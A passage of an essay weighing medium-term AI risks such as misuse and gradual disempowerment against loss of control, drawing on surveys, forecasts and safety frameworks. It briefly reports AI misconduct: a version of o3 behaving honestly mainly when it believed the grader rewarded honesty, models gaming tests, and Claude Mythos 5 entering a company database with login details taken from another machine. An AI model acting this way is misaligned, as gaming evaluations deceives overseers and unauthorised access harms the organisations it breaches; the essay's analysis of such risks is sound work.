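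### What people have handed over so far

Most of this argument concerns AI that does not exist yet, but researchers have started to look for early signs in how people use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a privacy-preserving method to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for conversations that might weaken a person's grip on reality or control over their decisions.

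About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. These rates are low, but chatbots are very widely used. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user and about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion. The risk also varied a great deal by subject, and software development, which made up about 40% of the conversations, carried very little of it.

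*Who's in Charge?* found fewer conversations in which disempowerment seemed to have happened than conversations in which it might. For example, a person who talks to a chatbot during a crisis may be very vulnerable and still get good advice. The sample covers one company's users for one week, so it cannot show whether people are growing more dependent. The study also measures only what happens to individuals. A man who lets a chatbot write every message to his wife has given up something important, even though his government still needs his taxes.

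Institutions are delegating more as well. For example, Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's own AI research, the kind of skilled work that people were supposed to move into as machines took over simpler jobs. Yet Anthropic's managers could still halt changes to its training environments when they saw problems there, so for now the company can reverse its decisions to delegate.

There is little sign so far that chatbots are changing people's opinions without their noticing, since the experiment with stealth persuasion found little effect. This is somewhat reassuring about culture, but the experiment lasted only eight weeks, far too short to test changes that might take a generation.

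Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures, including the share of national income that goes to workers and the number of major business decisions AI makes with little human involvement. They also suggest tracking how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for anyone to understand unaided. The US labour share, which they use to illustrate their argument, was still around 60% when they wrote, so it did not yet show the main trend their argument predicts.

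A falling labour share would show that people were losing economic influence, but not that the loss was permanent. Stronger evidence of permanence would be an institution trying and failing to take important work back from AI, because nobody remembered how to do the work, competitors would have ruined the institution, or the system prevented the change. Neither the study of Claude conversations nor the persuasion experiment tested for this.

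## Whether medium-term risks deserve more weight

Malicious use and structural risk could both, in principle, end in existential catastrophe. That doesn't mean people should work on them more than they do now, because some of the extra researchers and money would probably come from work on the control problem. The choice depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how much an extra researcher could do about it.

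### The case for a shift

People who want more attention for medium-term risks usually rely on some version of these claims:

1. Medium-term risks can be existential, either directly or by making another disaster worse.
2. They will arrive sooner than loss of control, or there is better evidence for them.
3. Few people work on them, given how serious they are.
4. Work done now can reduce them.
5. Much of that work will still help when AI is far more capable.

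Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen want people to take the first claim seriously even for AI already in use. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its introduction to the subject, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, gives the example of an AI that excels only at biotechnology. Such an AI could still help people develop dangerous pathogens.

Humanity can recover, though, from nearly every harm that such systems have done so far. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to worry much more about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. Yet they write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that these risks are unlikely to be existential. One reply is that a permanent tyranny would be existential even if it killed few people, and that weak institutions can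 turn a survivable pandemic into one that humanity doesn't survive. This is a good argument for studying coups and engineered viruses, but a weaker one for studying fake news. Someone might also care about 800 million deaths whether or not humanity recovered afterwards, and so would not need to show that the risk was existential.

The claim about timing was easier to defend when AGI seemed decades away. In September 2026, Paul Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If Christiano is right, people could lose control of AI before most slow social changes have properly started.

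People who think medium-term risks deserve more weight can point out that spies and criminals already use AI to break into computers, whereas nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system. But the harms seen in these break-ins are stolen files and ransom demands. Getting from these harms to the end of civilisation would take several steps that nobody has observed, as would getting from a model that cheats on a test to one that seizes power.

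Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement can reveal in advance whether one will happen. The distinction is useful, but it is an odd reason to study misalignment less, because research is unusually valuable when a risk may turn out to be zero and research can settle the question.

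Some medium-term risks are more neglected than others. Governments spent heavily on counter-terrorism, computer security and public health long before anyone worried about AI. One respondent to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, so wanted people who work on existential risk to spend less on it. The same respondent worried more about a lasting authoritarian state, which those agencies might help to create. So a coup with AI soldiers may be badly neglected even though bioterrorism isn't. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI of any kind, so the control problem doesn't have many people working on it either.

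Structural problems can also look too big to solve. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that protecting society takes laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. But individual organizations can do some of the work. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders for dangerous sequences, and a hospital can install software updates. The control problem is not obviously easier either, because researchers still struggle to distinguish a model with good goals from one that behaves well only to score well on tests.

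The last claim is the hardest to assess. Defences that keep a gang out of a hospital may be useless against a superintelligence. But the first dangerous system may be only slightly more capable than its predecessors. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 got into a real company's database using login details it had taken from another computer, and ordinary security measures can stop that sort of attack. If progress then becomes very fast, there may be no time to build better defences than those already in place.

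### Two ways to score a problem

Effective altruists compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Importance* is how much good solving the problem would do. *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more dollar would do.

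For example, suppose two problems are equally important and tractable, but the world spends $10 billion a year on the first and $10 million on the second. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 0.01% and on the second by 10%, so it does about a thousand times as much good if it goes to the second.

The method works best when progress comes in small steps and the problems are separate. It works less well for something like a treaty that needs ten signatures, which may be worthless with nine. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* also questions whether the method is adequate in a world where the climate, the food supply and the financial system all affect one another. Scoring each of these separately might miss a catastrophe that begins in one and spreads through the others.

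A rival test is based on how much is at stake (significance), how soon people have to act (urgency) and whether they will have to face the problem whatever else they do (unavoidability). A problem doesn't score higher for being neglected or lower for being hard. That suits a government, which can't ignore rising unemployment just because other people are already working on it. The test is less useful to a donor with $1 million, who can choose any problem and wants to know where the money will do the most good.

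The two tests can rank AI risks differently. Loss of control to a superintelligence is highly significant and, if the early forecasts are right, urgent. But people could avoid it by not building a superintelligence, while some medium-term risks are harder to avoid because AI that already exists will go on changing jobs, policing and politics even if companies stop developing better models now. Anyone who thinks that competition makes superintelligence inevitable will рate loss of control as unavoidable too.

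### Sexy and unsexy risks

The lawyer Karin Kuhlemann (2019), in *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, explains why some risks attract so little attention by distinguishing "sexy" risks, which get plenty of airtime and resources, from "unsexy" ones, which people neglect, play down or relabel as something else. According to *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting*, sexy risks are intellectually neat and centre on technology, while unsexy risks are gradual and come from how people behave. Soil erosion, unlike an asteroid, has no definite size, speed or date of arrival, and no single person causes it.

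Kuhlemann's *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019) uses overpopulation as its main example. This choice is debatable, since the United Nations expects the world's population to peak this century, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's earlier warning about a related "good-story bias", which can lead people to dismiss a boring scenario as too far-fetched.

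In Kuhlemann's terms, a superintelligence's sudden escape is a "sexy" risk, because it has a villain, a date and perhaps a technical fix. Gradual disempowerment is a very unsexy one. Kuhlemann's argument therefore supports studying slow structural change, but not medium-term risks in general, because some of them, such as a terrorist with an engineered virus, are at least as sexy as a rogue machine.

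There can also be good reasons to study well-defined risks. A researcher can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command and have an answer within weeks, but nobody can run an experiment on a state that slowly stops needing its citizens. Some of the neglect may be a sensible response to a problem that is hard to make progress on, and a risk is not more likely because people find it boring.

### What researchers thought in 2020 and 2023

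In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) is unusual because it compares different kinds of catastrophe. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had occurred. The scenarios were a hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over, the two endings in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

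The median was between 10% and 12.5% for all five scenarios. "Other scenarios" got 20%, although most of the ones people described had no public write-up. The researchers disagreed widely despite the similar medians. The middle half of the answers for the hostile superintelligence scenario ranged from 5% to 20%, and at least one person gave 70% or more for every scenario. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

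Even among these specialists, many of whom worked on safety, the median respondent assigned only 50% of the risk to the three scenarios with misaligned AI combined. The superintelligence scenario had received far more study than the others, and 69% of respondents had come to think it less likely since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that some may have changed their minds only because they came to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

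In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They worded the extinction question in several ways. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the 1,321 people who answered this version. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

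Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey, later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* about speculation on human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Grace replied that what most AI researchers think matters, and has defended the survey's methods at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Van Erven's complaint is a good one for setting priorities, because a 5% chance of catastrophe might come mostly from misaligned AI, in which case the money should go to the control problem, or mostly from wars and terrorism.

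The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question before the event. They had chosen to attend, and AI had become much more capable since 2023.

### Surveys and forecasts from 2026

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from people about to attend a small conference for leaders in existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and some respondents thought humanity could lose power and still have a good future.

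They also said where the field should put more or less effort. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeovers, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 to +2, that work scored +0.78, while work against a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14 areas that might deserve significantly more resources, well behind advocacy and policy.

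There are reasons to discount this apparently strong support for a shift, even though it came from people who might have been expected to resist one. A commenter pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had asked them to read essays that promoted work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many had probably formed their views before the event, and that attendees' votes had decided which essays became prominent. The low score for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did in February, so the same respondents might answer differently today.

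The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a broader panel, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They include the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. In that case, the median expert thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe this size, compared with about 30% if progress is slow.

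The median expert gave a 62% chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, will happen by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The forecasters mostly expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Language models learn from what people write, so their answers may mostly reflect human opinion.

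| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Panel of AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
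| 241 language models, 2026 | The same as the AI researchers | About 10% |

These figures are estimates of different things. A bloodless takeover or a permanent tyranny would count in the first two rows but not the third, while a pandemic that killed a billion people and then ended would count only in the third.

The panel's other forecasts suggest that medium-term risks would still matter if AGI arrived early. With rapid progress, the median forecast was that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031, compared with $46 billion with slow progress. Experts also gave a median probability of roughly 25% that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Faster progress makes misuse, political decline and loss of control all more likely, so it does not settle which of them should get additional funding.

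More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a November 2026 survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). A slowdown or halt would give people more time to deal with every risk on the list.

### A comparison with invented numbers

The larger of two risks is not always the better one to spend money on. Suppose malicious use of AI has a 0.2% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, or about 2% over ten years. Suppose also that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in those ten years and that, if it arrives, there is a 5% chance that people lose control of it for good. The overall risk from loss of control is then 60% of 5%, or 3%.

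Suppose the risk from misuse is 2% and the risk from loss of control is 3%, and a foundation has enough money to reduce either the first by a tenth or the second by a fiftieth. Work on misuse would remove 0.2 percentage points of risk, while work on loss of control would remove 0.06. The work on misuse would do over three times as much good, even though misuse is the smaller risk.

Now suppose that the overall chance of losing control is 90%. Cutting that by a fiftieth lowers it by 1.8 points. The benefit of work on misuse falls from 0.2 points to 0.02, because in nine out of ten cases where it prevents a terrorist attack, people lose control of AI anyway.

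| Where the money goes | Gain if loss of control is 3% likely | Gain if loss of control is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, which falls by a tenth | About 0.2 points | About 0.02 points |
| Loss of control, which falls by a fiftieth | About 0.06 points | About 1.8 points |

With these figures, the two choices are equally good when the chance of losing control is about 9%. The foundation should spend on control if the chance is higher than that, and on misuse if it is lower. Many serious estimates of existential risk from AI fall fairly close to 9%, on either side. Two people who agree about the method, misuse and what the money would achieve can therefore still fund different causes.

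The result is just as sensitive to what counts as an existential catastrophe. If the 0.2% a year referred to catastrophes of any kind, and humanity could recover from 19 out of 20 of them, work on misuse would remove only 0.01 points of existential risk. Control would then be the better choice even at 3%. The invented 2% may be generous, too. Someone who took the 2023 median of 5% for all existential risk from AI, and gave misuse about a tenth of it as the specialists did in 2020, would arrive at 0.5%. (It is crude to combine two surveys like this, since different people answered different questions.)

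Narayanan and Kapoor would object to estimating these probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There are no earlier AI catastrophes to count and no precise model of how one would happen, so the estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. A commenter on the survey of AI safety leaders cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from under one in a million to 37%, even with the most extreme answers at either end excluded.

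They are right that nobody should treat such numbers as measurements. But a foundation has to judge which risks matter more when it divides its budget, even if it doesn't write any numbers down. Writing them down at least lets people see which numbers the decision depends on.

### Control first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want governments to stop anyone from building one. If they are right, most work on medium-term risks will achieve very little in the end. A country might defeat terrorism, tax its AI companies and protect its elections, but its people would still die once someone built such a superintelligence anywhere in the world.

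You don't have to be as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares to put control first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a worldwide halt partly by citing people who are much less sure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a top researcher at the company put the chance of AI killing everybody at more than 10%. In the invented example, even 10% would be enough to favour control if all of it came from misaligned AI, but Amodei's figure may well include misuse.

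A halt to advanced AI development would need every relevant government and company to take part. Governments that distrust each other, or that depend on AI companies for revenue, are unlikely to agree to one or keep to it. People who prioritize the control problem therefore have reason to work on medium-term structural risks such as competition between states and the lobbying power of large companies, because these could determine whether a halt is possible. They have much less reason to care about other medium-term risks, such as email fraud.

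### Resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the opposite view. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity, whose enormous effects take decades to arrive. Electric power did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with people and organisations staying in control of it.

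Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. But capability leads to disaster only if an AI system also acquires power. Researchers who fear superintelligence assume that AI will acquire power, and try to make sure it uses that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from acquiring it. They want to rely on resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover, instead of trying to make every model safe or keep models from malicious users.

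One of their examples is a fraudulent email. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a thief. A model that refuses all such requests is useless to honest customers, but one that accepts them also helps the thief. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work no matter who wrote the message. Much the same applies to biology, where a terrorist who gets advice from a chatbot still has to buy materials and equipment.

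Kapoor and Narayanan add a precedent in their essay of May 2026. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could use them, but defenders adopted them as well, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds brought down major websites along the way, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI now. They also accept that restricting access to the most capable models may help in the short run. But openly available models are only months behind, so they think governments should use those months to improve defences.

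The argument is weakest on misalignment. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them as quickly as possible. They argue that the owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This assumes that a badly motivated system misbehaves during tests. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied was mostly honest when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, and such a model could pass tests repeatedly. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can catch it by looking inside a model and using other AI. They may be right, but developers have not solved the problem yet.

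They also leave military AI out of their analysis. This limit is reasonable for most purposes, but it excludes nuclear war and a coup with automated soldiers, which are two of the most plausible routes to existential catastrophe.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on alignment and governance. The remark about motives may be fair, but it is no evidence about AI. Rapid adoption is. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's own research shows that at least one industry has not taken decades to reorganise itself around AI.

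By November 2026 their emphasis had changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They chart views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and institutional obstacles that slow it down. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take the power seriously but not the obstacles. People who want to protect existing professions from change do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

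Kapoor and colleagues still think that human institutions will set the pace, and they have some evidence about AI research itself. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Such results can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the test regularly. Their plans include alignment, but only as one part of a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which resilience is the most neglected.

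### Spreading the money

Even a foundation that is sure of its numbers has reason to divide its money between misuse and loss of control, because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the tenth. In the example where loss of control is 3% likely, the first grant to prevent misuse removes 0.2 points of risk. If each further grant achieves half as much as the one before, the second removes 0.1 points and the third only 0.05. The first grant for control removes 0.06 points, so the foundation should make two grants to prevent misuse and then one for control. If loss of control is 90% likely, the foundation should by the same reasoning make roughly six or seven grants for control before its first to prevent misuse.

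Uncertainty is another reason to spread funding across different risks. Someone who can't decide whether the chance of losing control of AI is 3% or 90% may prefer a mix of work that does fairly well in both cases. This argument applies more to the world as a whole than to individuals. A virologist, for example, will probably do more good by working on pandemics than by splitting their time between pandemics and machine learning.

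The risks also affect one another. As 80,000 Hours points out, a misaligned AI could gather resources more easily if people had already given AI important jobs throughout the economy. Terrorists would be more dangerous if automated research produced new weapons faster than anyone could design defences. A grant that prevents one problem may therefore reduce another, and adding up the risks separately would miss this benefit.

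Calling for a portfolio can be a way to avoid setting priorities, though. Almost everyone in this debate, including most people who put the control problem first, wants some work on every risk. They disagree about how much work each risk should get, and about remedies that reduce one risk by making another worse.

### Remedies that help twice, and remedies that clash

| Measure | What it helps to prevent | What it could make worse |
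|---|---|---|
| Check orders for synthetic DNA | Bioterrorism, and an AI system that tries to obtain a virus | Very little, apart from cost and delay for laboratories |
| Improve security at hospitals and power grids | Attacks by gangs, states or misaligned AI | Very little |
| Require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Hidden misalignment, secret loyalties and cut safety tests | Very little |
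| Let only a few organisations have the most capable AI | Terrorism, and loss of control by a careless developer | Coups, and dependence on a single model |
| Publish the weights of capable models | Concentration of power | Terrorism, and loss of control |
| Let AI read users' private data to judge their intentions | Some malicious use | Surveillance, data theft and AI systems with too much access |

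Narayanan and Kapoor call measures like the first three "no regret" policies, because they help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an uncontrollable superintelligence. They also include early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. A person who fears terrorists and a person who fears misaligned AI can both support a rule requiring DNA companies to check their orders, without first agreeing on how likely each risk is.

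The fourth and fifth measures conflict. If a single government-backed project held all the most capable AI, inspectors would have one place to watch, but the project's managers would have the exclusive access that a coup requires. And if every company and ministry used the project's one model, a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

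Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise is unlikely to work, because the two dangers call for opposite policies. For now they favour competition and wide access, and cautiously support open models, but they want governments to be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect. However, a government can't recall a model once millions of people have downloaded it. In principle it could lift a restriction more easily, although whoever controls the only powerful AI may not want to give up that control.

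## Where attention and money go, and whether one concern crowds out another

People who disagree about which AI risks matter most also compete for attention. Critics say talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, and that this suits AI companies. Others reply that people can worry about two things at once, and that many remedies reduce both present and future harm. In survey experiments, warnings about extinction did not make people less worried about present harm. These experiments are good evidence about the public but weak evidence about institutions, which have limited budgets. Most institutions that deal with severe AI risks concentrate on malicious use and loss of control, and few cover structural risk.

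### The complaint about distraction

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One of those problems was software whose biased assessments led American courts to give Black defendants harsher sentences. Baum treats the article as typical of the presentists, who want to concentrate on existing AI (*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

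The argument intensified in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that this focus implied other harms were not happening, and noted that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of AI, called existential risk a "fantasy" and accused the signatories of interfering with regulation. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) challenged two well-known predictions that superintelligence would soon destroy humanity or make it obsolete.

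*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment in AI and makes technology executives more prominent, and these effects supposedly distract people from present harm. The step about investment is weak. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made more people worry about where AI was heading. More investment might even draw attention to present harm, because more people would use the products.

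The argument about executives is stronger. An executive who resists new laws while promising that the industry will regulate itself could well distract legislators from current problems. But companies also talk a great deal about immediate harms, which can damage their brands, and a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the Nature editorial with a principle from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, so someone who thinks extinction unlikely still has a reason to take it seriously. The paper also argues that people can care about both kinds of risk. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no work on extinction at all, but it doesn't help much with Riedl's point, because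 a research council still has to decide how much money each risk gets.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing a share with a total. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 40 hours a year on AI, 30 of them on biased software. Extinction risk then becomes a public issue, and the committee doubles its AI hearings to 80 hours, 40 of them on bias. Bias has fallen from 75% of the hearings to 50%, but the committee spends a third more time on it. If the committee had no hours to add, the same 50% share would have meant a cut from 30 hours to 20. So whether one concern crowds out another depends on whether it brings new attention. Counts of research papers are ambiguous in the same way, because a field can grow while its share of the literature shrinks.

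### What people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its present effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

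The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more overall. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large distraction effect. But participants read only a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. They could also rate both risks as serious without having to choose between them. A stricter test might give each participant $10 to divide between a charity that checks hiring software for discrimination and one that studies the control problem. If headlines about extinction led participants to shift money from the first charity to the second, that would be crowding out, even if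 their stated worries stayed the same.

The experiments show even less about people whose job is to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislator may remain just as worried about biased software and still have time to sponsor only one bill. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible.

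Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to draw many campaigners away from other causes. People who fear extinction also have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms.

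Governments have differed on whether to address newer concerns about AI alongside older ones. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous biology. In this case, the new concern seems to have been added to the older ones. In February 2025, however, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would study serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

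The British decision clearly narrowed an institution's work, but it fits poorly with the critics' claim that concern about extinction crowds out work on bias. Ministers cited crime and national security, so concern about malicious use did at least as much as concern about extinction to push bias aside. The *International AI Safety Report* also dropped bias from its 2026 edition. Neither change proves that total effort on bias fell, because other bodies may have taken up the work. But both show why a survey of newspaper readers can't settle whether one concern crowds out another, since it doesn't measure what institutions work on.

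### Proposals for a truce

Baum thinks the two camps have more in common than their dispute suggests. Someone who believes that all lives matter equally has a reason to oppose racial bias, and may end up caring mostly about the distant future if they extend that principle to people not yet born. Baum would therefore like both camps to unite as "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, against "intellectualists", who build AI because it is an interesting scientific problem.

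Societalists could work together on three things:

- *Norms.* A researcher who learns to ask how a medical system affects patients may keep the habit when working on something much more powerful.
- *Technical research.* In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described ways in which AI systems might cause unintended harm. People from both camps praised the paper, since the same problems could arise in a household robot or a superintelligence.
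- *Policy.* A government that hires experts to write rules for self-driving cars will still have some of them when harder questions come up.

Baum suggests putting near-term issues first in practice, because more researchers and politicians care about them, and some of the people this attracts may later come to worry about the long term too. This suggestion has held up fairly well, and message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues support it. Baum's choice of opponents, people who pursue AI out of intellectual curiosity, has held up less well. Commercial pressure now drives much of AI development, as when an executive cuts safety tests to beat a rival to market, and it doesn't fit either of Baum's new factions.

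In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, called the division into near-term and long-term camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between them. For example, a bank that learns to explain why its software refused a loan may help researchers understand what a more capable model is doing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen later offered their work on risk factors as a way to connect the two camps.

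Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested a more limited truce in 2021, based on an "incompletely theorised agreement", a legal term for agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. A civil rights lawyer might want outside audits of AI systems in order to find discrimination, while a safety researcher wants the same audits in order to find deception. Both can support a law requiring audits without agreeing on which problem is worse.

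Another proposal, from 2023, is to manage AI risks the way companies manage their own. A chemical manufacturer may have to prevent a spill this year while preparing for the decline of its whole industry, and its board wouldn't consider either task a distraction from the other. Managers place each risk on a grid by its likelihood and potential damage, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to somebody else (by buying insurance, for example) or stop the activity that causes it. On such a grid, biased software might be very likely and moderately harmful, while a runaway superintelligence might be unlikely but far more harmful.

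The grid includes some useful positions that the public argument tends to leave out. Someone could accept that AI might cause extinction but tolerate the risk for now because the best response is too expensive. Someone else could argue that regulators have enough time for both problems, which is a claim people can check. But placing a risk on the grid requires a probability, and people's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differ enormously. Two people with very different estimates would put the same risk at opposite ends of the grid, so the grid would not settle their disagreement.

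Some critics are also unlikely to fill in a grid with their opponents, because they think the disagreement is about politics and power. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who co-wrote the chapter on the three waves of existential risk research, have linked the preoccupation with existential risk to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Of these proposals, Stix and Maas's requires the least from people who distrust each other, since they only have to agree on a particular measure.

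### What the safety frameworks cover

The leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each would require. The 2025 versions were broadly alike. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and misaligned models that might undermine human control.

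The companies disagreed most about influence over people's opinions. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it in April 2025, planning to handle it through other rules, such as those on how customers may use its models. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework five months later.

None of the three frameworks had a category for structural risk. One reason is that they tie safeguards to what a single model can do. A company can test whether its model helps a beginner to grow a virus, but not whether governments will still need their citizens in 2045, because that depends on what thousands of other organisations do with AI. A company is also badly placed to deal with an AI race in which it is competing.

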